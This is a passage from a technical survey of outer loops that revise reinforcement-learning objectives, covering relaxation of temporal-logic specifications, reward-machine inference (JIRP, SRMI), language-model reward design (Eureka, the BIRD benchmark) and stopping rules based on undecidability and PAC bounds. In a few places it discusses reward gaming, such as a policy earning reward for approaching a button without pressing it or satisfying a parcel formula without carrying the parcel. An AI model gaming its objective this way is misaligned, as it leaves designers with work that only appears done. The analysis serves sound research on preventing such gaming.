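- For "at some time in this window", relaxing means making the window longer. The score is the extension divided by the longest extension the designer will tolerate.
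- For "throughout this window", relaxing means making the window shorter. The score is the time removed divided by the most the designer will tolerate.

A score of 0 means the plan meets the original subtask. A score of 1 means the plan would exceed the tolerance, and the subtask is then dropped. Two subtasks joined by "and" get the average of their scores, and two joined by "or" get the smaller one.

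For example, suppose a signal must stay above one level from time 15 to time 60 (46 steps), then fall below another level at some time from 75 to 120. One signal violates the first requirement for 9 steps, at either the start or the end of the window, but meets the second. With a tolerance of 46 steps, its scores are 9/46 and 0, which average about 0.10. Another signal violates the first requirement for 9 steps at each end of the window and meets the second 4 steps late. Its scores are 18/46 and 4/46, which average about 0.24, so the method ranks the first signal higher. Older timing measures use only the worst violation, so they score the two signals equally.

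However, averaging can lead the method to abandon the most important subtask to keep the others on time. If a task has ten equally weighted subtasks, dropping one gives an average penalty of 0.1, while meeting all ten late, each by 15 percent of its tolerance, gives 0.15. The method would therefore drop one. A designer who disagrees with that choice would need to weight the subtasks unequally.

Buyukkocak and Aksaray use this measure for planning, with a known model of how the robot moves. The planner can check every possible extension in a single calculation. An outer loop has no such model and would have to train policies to test whether a longer window helps. It could therefore easily relax a deadline that a better policy would have met.

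### Violating an unchanged formula as little as possible

The third approach keeps the formula as written and penalizes each violation. The method of Cai and colleagues first converts the LTL formula to an automaton, which moves from state to state according to which statements are true at each moment, such as "the robot is in region 3". Normally, the automaton can make a move only if the right statements are true. The relaxed version allows the move anyway but adds a penalty for each statement that would have to change. For example, if a move requires the robot to be in region 3 and the robot cannot get there, the automaton can move as if the robot had arrived, with a penalty of 1.

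The rest of the method has three steps:

1. A path planner searches for the route with the lowest total of distance + β × violation cost, where β is so large that avoiding violations always comes first.
2. The software splits this route into reach-avoid tasks.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy for each task, with rewards for getting closer to the end of the planned path.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to keep visiting three regions, one of which was surrounded by obstacles. The planned route skipped that region and kept returning to the other two. After Cai and colleagues removed the obstacles, the same method completed the original task exactly. The designer therefore doesn't need to know beforehand whether a task is possible. The planner can skip a region, but it never routes the robot through an obstacle because it considers only collision-free paths.

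Cai and colleagues prove that the combined policy violates the formula as little as possible, provided each trained policy completes its own reach-avoid task. However, the planner minimizes violations using only the map, without accounting for the robot's abilities. If a gap is wide enough on the map but too tight for the robot to steer through, the planner will choose it and the trained policy will fail.

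This approach also leaves a gap when the designer has set a required success probability. Cai and colleagues count a task as feasible if some policy has any chance of completing it. An earlier paper, *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020), includes a required probability. Its first priority is to meet that probability if the task is feasible, and its second is to minimize violations if the probability of success is zero. Neither priority covers the situation that most often triggers an outer loop, in which the robot can complete the task but not often enough, such as half the time when the designer requires 95 percent.

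### What success on a relaxed task leaves open

Relaxation reverses the inequality that holds for a refinement as Ambadkar and colleagues define it. If φ′ is a relaxation that still accepts every trajectory satisfying φ, then for any policy π,

Pr_π(φ) ≤ Pr_π(φ′).

A policy that misses the threshold on the relaxed task also misses it on the original task. If it meets the threshold on the relaxed task, its success rate on the original may still be anywhere from zero up to its success rate on the relaxed task.

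The effect on learning can be worse than the inequality suggests, because the relaxed task may favor a different policy. Suppose a robot must arrive within 60 steps in 95 percent of runs. On a short route, it arrives after 58 steps in 90 percent of runs and never arrives in the rest. On a long route, it arrives after 70 steps in 99 percent of runs. Neither route meets the requirement, so the designer extends the deadline to 75 steps. Only the long route now passes, so the loop will choose it, even though it never meets the original deadline and the short route does in 90 percent of runs.

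Whether that is a good outcome depends on why the deadline was there. The long route is better if a parcel delivered after 70 steps is only slightly less useful, but it is useless if the task is to catch a train that leaves after 60. The formula does not contain this information, so the designer has to choose which requirements to relax and by how much. Testing the final policy against the original formula as well as the relaxed one would at least show how often it still meets the original requirement.

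Relaxing a requirement too early can also hide a problem that refinement would have solved. In the trap example, a designer who lowered the threshold for the whole task to 0.7 could have accepted the original policies and never removed the trap from Mid. It therefore makes sense to try refinement and redistribution before relaxing any requirement.

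## Rewriting the objective to fit observed rewards or scores

Refinement, redistribution and relaxation all start from a formula the designer wrote, and none of them can detect that the formula is wrong. In the earlier parcel example, the formula mentions only locations, so the robot can satisfy it without carrying the parcel. Finding this error requires evidence from outside the objective, such as a customer's confirmation that the parcel arrived.

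Some loops use observed rewards or scores to infer a formal rule for the reward. Others have a language model write reward functions as code, train a policy on each, and keep the code whose policy scores best on a separate measure.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that reads events and pays rewards. At each step the environment supplies a label ℓ, which lists the relevant events that have just happened, such as "picked up the parcel". The machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and two rules:

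- δ(v, ℓ) gives the next state after the machine reads ℓ in state v;
- σ(v, ℓ) gives the reward it pays for that step.

The current state serves as a memory, so the reward can depend on what the agent did earlier.

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that must drive from A to B without breaking right-of-way rules. The car must stop for exactly one time step at each intersection on an ordinary road and must not stop at all on a priority road. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching B lawfully and 0 otherwise. The reward machine for this task has separate states for driving on a priority road, driving on an ordinary road, standing at an intersection on an ordinary road, and having broken a rule. If the car stays at the intersection for a second time step, the machine moves to the rule-broken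 state and gives no reward from then on.

When the machine is known, an algorithm called QRM can learn from it efficiently. QRM keeps a separate set of action values for each machine state. After every step, it updates each set using the reward the machine would have given in that state, so a single drive also improves the car's estimates for machine states it was not in.

### Inferring the machine from contradictions

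JIRP, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues introduced, is for agents that do not know the machine and can only observe the rewards. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess H.
2. Run one episode of QRM with H. Record the labels λ = ℓ₁…ℓₖ and the observed rewards ρ = r₁…rₖ, which together form a trace.
3. If H predicts exactly these rewards, so that H(λ) = ρ, keep H and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, the trace is a counterexample. Add it to a set X, infer the smallest machine that reproduces every trace in X, reset the action values and return to step 2.

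Suppose the parcel robot starts with the designer's mistaken rule, a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 at Goal. The robot drives to Goal with empty hands and receives 0. This contradicts the machine, so JIRP replaces it with a one-state machine that gives 0 at Goal. Later, while exploring, the robot picks up the parcel, takes it to Goal, and receives 1. A one-state machine cannot give both 0 and 1 for the same event, so the smallest consistent machine now has two states. It starts in a state where Goal gives 0, and picking up the parcel moves it to a state where Goal gives 1.

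The two traces do not determine which state the machine enters after a visit to Goal without the parcel. If JIRP picks the wrong state, the machine will predict a reward for visiting Goal twice without the parcel. The next robot to try this will produce a new counterexample that corrects the error.

JIRP revises its reward machine when observed rewards contradict it, whereas AutoSpec makes revisions when the success rate is low. If a car breaks the rules in every episode and the machine correctly predicts zero reward, JIRP leaves the machine unchanged. JIRP also depends on luck at the start, because it can't infer the parcel rule until the robot has delivered a parcel.

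JIRP must use the smallest machine consistent with the traces in X. Otherwise, it could use a huge machine that memorizes every trace and predicts nothing useful about new ones. The proof that JIRP eventually learns an optimal policy if its episodes are long enough also relies on this requirement. But finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Xu and colleagues translate the question of whether a consistent machine with k states exists into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a formula true. They start with k = 1 and increase k until the solver finds a machine.

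Three changes make JIRP faster:

- **Batches.** It collects counterexamples for a fixed number of episodes before inferring a new machine.
- **Transfer.** It copies action values from an old state to a new one if the two machines would pay the same rewards from those states for every possible sequence of labels.
- **An approximate search.** It builds a tree that reproduces every trace, then merges states as long as the result still fits the data. This takes polynomial time but may not find the smallest machine, so the proof no longer applies.

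In the driving task, JIRP learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while the two comparison methods still earned almost no reward after as many as two million. One of those methods was poorly suited to the task because it remembered only whether each event had ever happened, which is not enough to tell whether the car has stopped once at the current intersection. JIRP also did better on errands in a simulated office and on crafting tasks modeled on the game Minecraft, where the other methods reached 50 to 60 percent of the best possible reward in the time allowed. All these experiments used the approximate search, the version of JIRP without a proof.

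In a typical driving run, JIRP inferred a reward machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of events that could occur on that map. The two machines might give different rewards on another map.

### Noisy rewards

JIRP requires an exact match between predicted and observed rewards. If the reward for a delivery is 0.97 one day and 1.02 the next, no reward machine can reproduce both traces. Even when the traces do not conflict directly, JIRP infers larger and larger machines to fit differences that are only noise.

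Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the long version of a 2022 conference paper, address this by letting each transition pay a random reward. Their algorithm, SRMI, needs to know a bound ε on how far a reward can stray from its average. A trace is consistent with the machine if, at every step,

|observed reward − predicted average| ≤ ε.

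When a trace breaks this rule, SRMI first tries to repair the machine by shifting its predicted averages while keeping its states and transitions. It infers a new machine only if no shift works. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the machine predicts an average of 1 for a delivery. The robot receives 0.98 for one delivery and 0.85 for the next. The second reward is too far from 1, but both are within 0.1 of 0.9, so SRMI can change the prediction to 0.9. If the robot then receives 0 for delivering a damaged parcel, no single prediction is within 0.1 of both 0 and 0.98. SRMI then has to infer a machine that distinguishes damaged parcels from intact ones, which it can do only if the labels record the damage.

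Corazza and colleagues tested SRMI on a mining task and a farming task with noisy rewards. SRMI learned the best policy in both, while JIRP timed out trying to fit the noise. They also tried to average out the noise by replaying each counterexample several times. This was slower than SRMI in the mining task and failed in the farming task, because the agent almost never saw the same trajectory again. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

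SRMI can separate two kinds of outcome only if the noise does not hide the difference between them. It therefore suits rewards that vary a little around the right value, but not loops that measure success with a detector that is sometimes completely wrong. Suppose a sensor reports 1 for success and 0 for failure but is wrong 5 percent of the time. Either outcome can then produce either number, so ε has to be 0.5. A one-state machine that always predicts 0.5 is then consistent with every possible trace, so SRMI would never find a contradiction.

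The labels can be noisy too. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) generates several plausible versions of each noisy trace and infers a reward machine from all of them. It also addresses a problem that arises when learning alternates between the machine and the policy. Once the policy exploits the current machine, its traces stay close to the best known path, so the next inference has little variety in its data. The method therefore adds artificial traces generated from the existing machine.

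### The reward design problem

JIRP tries to recover the rule behind the rewards it observes. Loops that write reward code have a different aim, which is to find any reward that leads the base learner to a good policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, traces the idea to 2009 work by Singh, Lewis and Barto and states it as a formula:

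R* ∈ argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[F(A_M(R))].

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, A_M(R) is the policy the base learner produces when trained in environment M with reward R, and F is the fitness, a separate measure of how well the policy does the task. The expectation E averages over the randomness of training. If the designer has a written specification, F could be the probability that the policy satisfies it.

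Because the base learner appears in the formula, the best reward for one algorithm may not be the best for another. Similarly, a formula that is too coarse for one learner can be adequate for another. The researchers used a weaker learner in some tests because a stronger one would have solved several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward.

Most systems of this kind repeat five stages:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads a description of the task, and often the environment's source code, and writes candidate rewards.
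2. **Check.** The software tests whether each candidate runs and returns valid numbers. Some systems also check that it ranks stored successful trajectories above failed ones.
3. **Train.** The base learner trains a policy on each remaining candidate.
4. **Evaluate.** The system scores the policies and collects other feedback, such as how each part of the reward changed during training.
5. **Select.** The system keeps one or more candidates, and the language model revises them in the next round.

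The best-known example is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024. In one run, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the checks, and Eureka trained a policy on each for one million steps. The best policy succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward function and showed the language model how the function's components for reaching, pressing and centering had changed during training. The language model then revised the function.

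The spread from 0 to 89 percent shows that the checks in stage 2 are a poor test of a reward's usefulness. It also explains why these systems train on several candidates per round, since a system that wrote only one reward might have written the one that never worked.

Choosing the best of several scores makes the winner look better than it is. If eight policies each have a true success rate of 80 percent and the system tests each with 100 rollouts, the highest score will average about 86 percent. With 40 such policies, it will average about 88 percent. Fresh rollouts of the chosen policy remove this bias, as with AutoSpec's four attempts per edge.

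### Benchmark scores and vision-language judges

The result of a search depends heavily on where the scores in stage 4 come from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls methods *supervised* if they use the benchmark's own score and *unsupervised* if they do not use it. In some unsupervised methods, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) judges pictures of the policy in action. In others, a person watches videos and writes comments.

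A judge makes the method usable when nobody has programmed a test of success, but it can assess only what the pictures show. It can easily assess whether a button is down, but it can't assess how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm, and doing the task properly may depend on that pressure.

The paper's benchmark, called BIRD, provides a common implementation of 14 published methods. Each is a short configuration file that says how to carry out every stage, and methods that make the same choice share the same code. This matters because two published systems may differ in their language model, base learner and training time as well as in the idea under test. Six of the 14 took part in the main comparison:

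| Method | How it searches | What ranks the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best candidate so far | Score |
| REvolve | Mutates and combines rewards within several separate populations | Score |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of earlier rewards | Score |
| R* | Extends Eureka by swapping components between rewards and adjusting their numbers | Score |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and tries to screen out bad ones before training | Nothing |
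| RDA | Splits the task into subtasks and revises the best candidate | Vision-language judge |

The supervised methods' "score" was the reported benchmark score on only 10 of the 21 tasks. These were the robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, which come with a success flag that the methods used. On the other 11 tasks, the methods ranked policies by the environment's reference reward, a detailed reward hand-written by the environment's makers. The language model never saw this reward's code, but the search still benefited from using the reward to rank policies. A designer with a new task might have no such reward.

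### How the methods compared

The other tasks were five standard simulated-movement problems, four in which a robot helps a patient, and two in which a humanoid robot walks or crawls. Every method except CARD ran for five rounds with eight candidates per round, so one search trained 40 policies. CARD trained about a tenth as many. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards and judged the pictures. The researchers repeated each search five or ten times, depending on the task.

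REvolve did best on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA was ahead. The differences among the other methods were too small to rank them reliably. Later rounds improved the results less and less, probably because most reward functions are weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights.

The equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but they kept some methods from running as their inventors intended. RF-Agent normally runs for 11 rounds but had only five. REvolve normally generates 16 candidates per round, spreads them over 13 populations and can use human preferences to rank them. Here it had eight candidates and three populations, and it ranked policies by score. The results show which search procedure works best at this budget, and another budget could change the order.

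The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- **Best checkpoint.** Training saves the policy at intervals. The system evaluates the version that earned the most under the candidate reward, instead of the last version.
- **Summarized feedback.** The language model receives a summary of the results.
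- **Task success as the fitness.** The system ranks candidates by whether their policies complete the task.
- **A longer history.** The language model sees the last four turns of the conversation.

The other 26 showed no clear benefit. Some of these sound useful, such as giving the language model advice on writing rewards, showing it the environment's source code, and reporting each reward component separately. Splitting the candidates into separate populations did not clearly help either, although REvolve, the strongest published method, is built around that idea. Splitting may help only in combination with REvolve's other features.

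With 30 tests at the 95 percent level, chance would produce about 0.75 false "clear benefits" on average, so one of the four could be a fluke. The intervals are also based on only nine tasks. Still, the success of ranking by task completion is consistent with the formula for the reward design problem, since the fitness measure limits how good a search's results can be.

### Two simple recipes

The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started with RDA and tested 24 configurations on four of the Meta-World tasks, mostly changing one thing at a time. The last configuration, ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent interval of 0.11 to 0.32. It makes five additions to RDA:

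- the language model describes its design before writing the code;
- the system evaluates the best checkpoint;
- the judge gives a score on a continuous scale;
- the judge sees numerical data about the robot's state as well as pictures;
- the system keeps the current best reward unless a new one beats it.

A second recipe, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by score instead of by the judge's rating.

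The researchers compared every run of each method with every run of the others on the same task and counted how often each method scored higher. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and the order was the same without the tasks used to develop ERA-U. ERA-S clearly led REvolve, but the researchers say that ERA-U ranks above every supervised method "except REvolve", so second and third place are probably too close to rank. Every method got the maximum score on one easy task. On the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and older methods on seven, while ERA-S and ERA-U tied on one.

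Only one of the five additions, the best checkpoint, was among the four choices that had clearly helped in the earlier tests, which tried choices one at a time. Writing a design description first had shown no clear benefit in those tests, so they did not predict which combination would work.

ERA-U does not use the benchmark score during a search, but the researchers used that score to choose among the 24 configurations. Someone who applies ERA-U to a new task benefits from that earlier use of the score. A designer developing a similar recipe for a different kind of problem would need a trustworthy measure of success.

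### Telling the language model what went wrong

The language model can see from a score that a reward failed, but not why. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat this as a debugging problem. Their system compares training results with a list of typical failures, such as intermediate rewards that outweigh the reward for finishing, and passes the diagnosis to the language model. The language model keeps revising the reward until the measured success rate reaches a threshold, so the system is closer to the loops in earlier sections than Eureka is.

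On a small grid where the agent must find a key and open a door, the success rate was 2.3 percent without extra rewards and 97.6 percent after the revisions. On a harder grid task, the success rate was 31.2 percent with a reward written in a single attempt and 86.7 percent after revision, with large differences between runs.

Control experiments suggest that the diagnosis of each run contributed only part of these gains. Success rates fell sharply when the language model received the training numbers without a diagnosis, but recovered much of the difference when it also received a fixed list of failure types, with no indication of which had occurred. Simply generating several candidates with the same number of training episodes was also competitive.

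*CRAFT* (2025) is a system for teams of robots. A vision-language model uses the reason for the failure and plots of each reward component during training to find the fault and write advice, and a language model then rewrites the reward. Three rounds were enough in the reported experiments. *MLREF* (2026) divides the reward into separate modules and tries to identify which one caused a change in performance, so that useful modules are kept when the language model replaces the rest.

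### Language models and formal specifications

A language model could also revise a temporal-logic formula or a reward machine after training fails. This would combine the model's general knowledge with an objective that software can check. As of early December 2026, no published system appears to do this when a policy misses its success threshold.

The closest method is LARL-RM, an extension of JIRP introduced in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes an automaton that specifies which sequences of events could earn a reward, and JIRP considers only reward machines consistent with it. If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the automaton rules out, LARL-RM adds the sequence to the prompt and requests a new automaton. After a fixed number of requests, it continues without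 the language model, so a wrong automaton cannot restrict the search forever.

In one test, the automaton required a car to pass a particular intersection on the way to its destination, although any route would do. After the agent earned a reward on another route, the language model relaxed the objective by dropping the requirement. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that LARL-RM learned about 30 percent faster than the same method without a language model on two small driving tasks, with five runs of each.

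The check can catch an automaton that is too strict, because the agent can earn a reward that the automaton rules out, but it never catches one that is too lenient. In the extreme case, the language model could write an automaton that allows every sequence, which would always pass the check and never speed up learning.

More recent systems use language models to write formal objectives but check them against something other than training results. *ARM-FM* (2025) and *RM-VLM* (2026) generate reward machines from task descriptions before training begins. *RM-VLM* also uses a vision-language model to detect the events the reward machine takes as input, and treats its answers as noisy. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) translates a requirement into temporal logic, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and uses the result to correct the formula. With strong models, 98.0 to 99.2 percent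 of the formulas were correct. This can find a mistranslation, but if the designer forgot to mention the parcel, the translation back will leave it out too.

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses a language model to split a task into subtasks and a logic solver to check the result. Among other things, the solver checks that every trajectory that achieves the overall goal also completes each subtask, which prevents the language model from adding an unnecessary step. This implication, from success on the whole task to success on the subtask, is the reverse of the one AutoSpec guarantees.

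Results from outside reinforcement learning suggest that revisions by a language model need an independent check. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) studied systems in which one language model reviews a formal specification and another repairs it. These systems broke more specifications than they fixed. When deterministic rules found the errors instead, the repairs damaged only 1.3 percent of the correct specifications. An outer loop can limit such damage by keeping the old objective until a policy trained on the new one does better, as ERA-U does.

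### What these loops gain and lose beside AutoSpec

When AutoSpec's revisions are sound, as Ambadkar and colleagues intend, a policy that meets the threshold on the revised task also meets it on the original. With reward code, a high reward doesn't guarantee success. If the code rewards moving the gripper toward a button, a policy can earn a very high reward without ever pressing the button. The reward is therefore not a reliable measure of success, and the loop has to measure success separately in every round.

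The lack of a guarantee matters less than it seems if the loop can test policies against the designer's formula, because enough fresh rollouts of the final policy support the same claim about its satisfaction probability, regardless of which reward produced it. It matters most when the only measure is a rough substitute, such as a judge looking at pictures. The loop then has neither a logical link to the original task nor a reliable test of it. In the BIRD experiments, some high-scoring policies behaved in ways that human raters found unnatural.

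Most of these loops also rank candidates instead of comparing them with a threshold, so they select a winner even if every policy fails. The best of the eight rewards in Eureka's button-pressing example would not satisfy a designer who needed 95 percent success. A designer can easily add a threshold by testing the final winner with fresh rollouts and reporting failure if it falls short. For a threshold of 0.99, this test requires the 299 straight successes calculated earlier, whereas testing all 40 policies in a search to the same overall standard would require 666 for each policy.

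But these loops can correct errors that AutoSpec cannot. If the designer's formula forbids a safe corridor that is the only way to Goal, every refinement also forbids the corridor, so AutoSpec cannot fix the mistake. If the formula is too lenient, as in the parcel example, a refinement could in principle add the missing requirement. However, AutoSpec learns only from whether trajectories satisfy the formula, and the empty-handed robot satisfies it. JIRP can correct both errors if the agent receives the true reward and explores enough to encounter the contradiction. A reward-writing loop can find a policy that uses the corridor or carries the parcel if its fitness measure gives credit for doing so.

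Both kinds of loop treat the outside signal as correct. If the customer's confirmation system recorded every arrival as a delivery, JIRP would infer a reward machine that rewards trips that deliver nothing, and a reward-writing loop would select policies that make such trips.

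## Deciding when to stop revising

When a policy keeps missing its threshold, an outer loop can revise the objective again, train for longer or give up. The success rate alone does not show which is right, because at least four problems can produce the same low number:

- **A coarse specification.** The learner earns credit for choices that ruin the rest of the run, and a refinement may help.
- **Unfinished training.** The same objective would work with more steps.
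- **Poor exploration.** The learner has never tried the actions that work. A denser reward, a waypoint or a different algorithm may help.
- **An unattainable threshold.** No policy in this environment succeeds often enough, so the designer has to change the requirement or the environment.

An unlucky batch of rollouts can make a good policy look bad, so the loop should first collect enough rollouts to rule that out.

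### Evidence about the cause

The learning curve is the easiest evidence to collect. If the success rate is still rising when training ends, more training is the obvious next step. A flat curve is harder to interpret. In the four-state example from the first section, a learner that maximizes discounted reward stalls at 50 percent, although a policy that waits would always succeed. Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that every discounted reward for reaching a target fails this way in some environment, even if the reward can depend on the agent's entire history. Maximizing the long-run average reward per step avoids the problem for reaching a target or staying safe, but most standard algorithms use discounting.

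In the labyrinth's lava room, subsystem 4's success rate stalled at 0.88, and Neary and colleagues concluded that random slips made its requirement unreachable however long it trained. They may be right, but the flat training curve shows only that this learner had stopped improving. The grid is small and its slip rate is known, so a standard planning algorithm could calculate the best possible success rate exactly.

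Breaking down the success rate by starting state can reveal a trap. Suppose Mid → Goal succeeds 78 percent of the time. If nearly all the failures begin in one corner of Mid, that corner may be a trap, but if they are spread evenly, slips or unfinished training are more likely. With 1,000 rollouts spread over 20 equal patches of Mid, about 50 start in each patch. If all 50 from one patch fail, the policy's success rate there is below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Another policy might still get out of that patch, so if the loop removes a patch that was only difficult, it may lower the best success rate any policy can achieve on the refined task.

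A second learner that reaches the required success probability proves that the threshold is attainable. Even partial success can rule out some explanations for the first learner's failure. In the 100-room building, LSTS never completed the edges into M4, M5 or the goal, but DiRL with AutoSpec completed the whole task about 60 percent of the time. LSTS therefore failed because of how it was learning, not because the route was blocked. If both learners had failed, the comparison would have shown less, because Ambadkar and colleagues trained the edge policies with PPO in both cases and any weakness of PPO would have affected both.

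Showing that a threshold is unattainable requires an upper bound on the success rate of every possible policy. None of this evidence provides that bound, which usually comes from a planner. In the randomized 100-room buildings, a simple search through the doors would show whether any route connects Start to Goal. It would also help explain the branches that Ambadkar and colleagues call "stochastically blocked", where success stayed below 5 percent after refinement. Some of these may have had no route at all, and others only a difficult one. The search can only prove that a task is impossible, because the robot may be unable to follow a route that exists on the map.

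### What undecidability rules out

Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no refinement algorithm can be both sound and complete. A complete algorithm would find a suitable refinement whenever one exists. Their argument starts from the simpler problem of deciding whether a given policy reaches a region with probability at least p. This problem is undecidable for general continuous environments and for environments that can run arbitrary computer programs, which means that no algorithm solves it correctly in every case.

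No algorithm can decide for every environment whether a policy's success probability is at least 0.95. An environment could run a computer program one instruction at a time and move the robot to the goal if the program halts, regardless of the robot's actions. Every policy would then succeed with probability 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever. An algorithm that could decide the success question for every environment could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

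The construction needs an environment with unlimited memory and time. In a finite environment with known transition probabilities, such as the gridworld labyrinth, a planner can compute the best success probability. The construction also fails under a time limit, because an algorithm can run the program for that many steps and check whether it has halted. Rollouts in the n-rooms tests also have to end, so the argument does not cover those tests as run, although continuous states may make exact answers difficult for other reasons.

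The conclusion about completeness also goes too far. Undecidability rules out an algorithm that always stops with the right answer, but a complete algorithm, as defined here, only has to find a refinement when there is one. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. Similarly, if the environment is a program that flips coins, an algorithm can follow every sequence of flips for longer and longer and add up the probabilities of those that reach the goal. If the policy's true success probability is above p, this total will eventually pass p. A search could run this check on every combination of refinement and policy that a computer can write down, giving each a little more time in turn, and it would eventually find one that works if there is one. This search would be sound and complete, although it would be too slow to be practical and would run forever on an impossible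 task.

Undecidability prevents a revision loop from always detecting failure. AutoSpec misses refinements for a different reason. It never combines two operations on one edge, so it could miss a refinement even in a small grid where a planner can compute every answer.

### What a finite number of samples can guarantee

A planner needs the transition probabilities, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm has to estimate them from samples. The usual standard for such algorithms is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses an accuracy ε and an error probability δ, and the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it uses may depend only on ε, δ, and the numbers of states and actions.

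A PAC guarantee would provide a stopping rule. If the returned policy's success probability is below p − ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ no policy can meet the threshold p.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this guarantee is possible for a linear temporal logic formula only if the formula is "finitary". A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trajectory determine whether the trajectory satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" is not.

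Their proof uses a pair of environments that look the same until something rare happens. Picture a robot in a room with two buttons. Each press of the good button opens the way to the goal with probability p̃ and otherwise does nothing. Each press of the bad button locks the robot in forever with the same probability. A robot that always presses the good button will eventually succeed, and one that always presses the bad button never will. Until a press has some effect, the robot can only guess which button is which. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

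N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p̃)

presses during learning. With δ = 0.1, that is 1,609 presses if p̃ is 1 in 1,000 and 16,094 if p̃ is 1 in 10,000. Because p̃ is unknown and could be smaller still, no number of presses chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this pair of environments, with p̃ between 0.1 and 0.001. As p̃ fell, the algorithms needed many more samples to have a 90 percent chance of finding a near-optimal policy.

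Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time. In a later tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that the impossibility also holds for inefficient learners. No number of samples, however large, would be enough if it had to be set without knowing the transition probabilities.

A time limit removes the difficulty. Suppose the robot has 100 steps and p̃ is one in a million. Even the good button succeeds only about 0.01 percent of the time, so choosing the bad one lowers the success probability by at most about 0.01 percentage points. If p̃ is large enough for the choice to matter within 100 steps, the learner can detect the difference with a manageable number of samples.

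The theorem's impossibility result therefore applies to an outer loop only if the task has no time limit. A finite trajectory can complete any SpectRL task, but without a time limit no finite trajectory can show that the robot will never reach its target. The tutorial's version of SpectRL includes a limit of H steps, and ICRL gives each subsystem a time limit, so both avoid the impossibility result. Avoiding it does not give them a PAC guarantee, because the positive half of the theorem concerns an algorithm designed for finite sets of states and actions, whereas these loops use PPO, often in continuous spaces.

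If a task has no time limit, the revision loop can still use runs of limited length to confirm that a policy meets the required success probability. If each run is stopped after 100 steps, any run that has reached the target by then also succeeds at the unlimited task, so a lower confidence limit on the probability of success within 100 steps is valid for the unlimited task too. But the other runs might have succeeded later, so without further assumptions the same data cannot establish that the task is infeasible.

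### Upper bounds that depend on an assumption

PAC guarantees become possible again, even without a time limit, if we assume a minimum for the transition probabilities, such as that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that guesses this minimum and keeps lowering its guess. At stage k, it sets the assumed minimum, the accuracy and the error probability all to 1/2^k.

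At each stage the algorithm calculates lower and upper bounds on the best possible success probability. It estimates every transition probability from counts, then reduces each estimate by a margin calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. The lower bound treats the subtracted probability as failure, and the upper bound treats it as success. For example, suppose the robot's only action has led to the goal in 800 of 1,000 attempts and to a dead end in the other 200. With an error allowance of 5 percent for each estimate, the margin is about 0.043. The cautious estimates are 0.757 for the goal and 0.157 for the dead end, leaving 0.086 unassigned. The lower bound is 0.757 and the upper bound is 0.757 + 0.086 = 0.843, so the robot cannot meet a threshold of 0.95.

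This conclusion holds only if the dead end has no exit. Where the robot can move in a loop, the upper bound stays at 1 until the algorithm treats the loop as having no exit, which it does after enough attempts without finding one. With an assumed minimum exit probability of 0.01 per attempt and a 5 percent allowed chance of error, this takes 299 attempts.

In the four-state example, the robot leaves the waiting state with probability 0.005 per step, which is below the assumed minimum. There is a 22 percent chance that it fails to leave in 299 attempts. The algorithm would then treat the waiting state as a trap, and its upper bound would fall toward 0.5, although the best policy succeeds every time. A later stage with a lower assumed minimum could correct the mistake, but a loop that had already declared the task infeasible would never reach that stage.

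Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies after some finite stage. Nobody running the algorithm can tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. For four states, two actions and transition probabilities in multiples of one tenth, their general lower bound on the gap is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, which would put the stage at 78.

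Good policies appeared much sooner in practice. When the researchers tested a version with practical adjustments on nine standard benchmarks, the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one benchmark, where processes compete for shared resources, the upper and lower bounds only began to converge around stage 16, when the assumed minimum was 1 in 65,536. A loop may therefore find an excellent policy long before it can prove that no better one exists.

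### How the loops stop

The loops in earlier sections follow very different stopping rules:

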